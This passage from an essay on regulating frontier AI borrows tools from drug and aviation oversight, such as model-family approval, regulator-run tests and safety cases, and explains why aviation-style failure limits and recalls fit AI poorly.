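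The burden of proof also carries over to frontier AI, as do incident reports, surprise inspections and the power to withdraw a product that the company runs itself. None of these requires a precise estimate of risk, and regulators in other industries have used them for decades while still learning about the dangers.

The regulator would need to approve something broader than a single version of a model. It could approve a family of models for a stated range of capabilities and a stated kind of release. The company and the regulator would agree beforehand which updates require a new review, an approach the FDA already uses for some medical software. The regulator would also have to examine the accumulated changes together from time to time. Approval would rest on a safety case with a wide margin for error, backed by tests that the regulator runs itself, rather than on a pass mark or a failure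 rate.

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit can't be applied to AI because nobody has the failure data to calculate such a figure. A large trial of a model wouldn't represent its later use, as a drug trial is assumed to, because attackers will deliberately use the model in ways the trial didn't include. Recalling a model doesn't help once people have downloaded it. A national regulator can ground an airplane within its borders, but it can't protect its citizens from a dangerous model running in another country.
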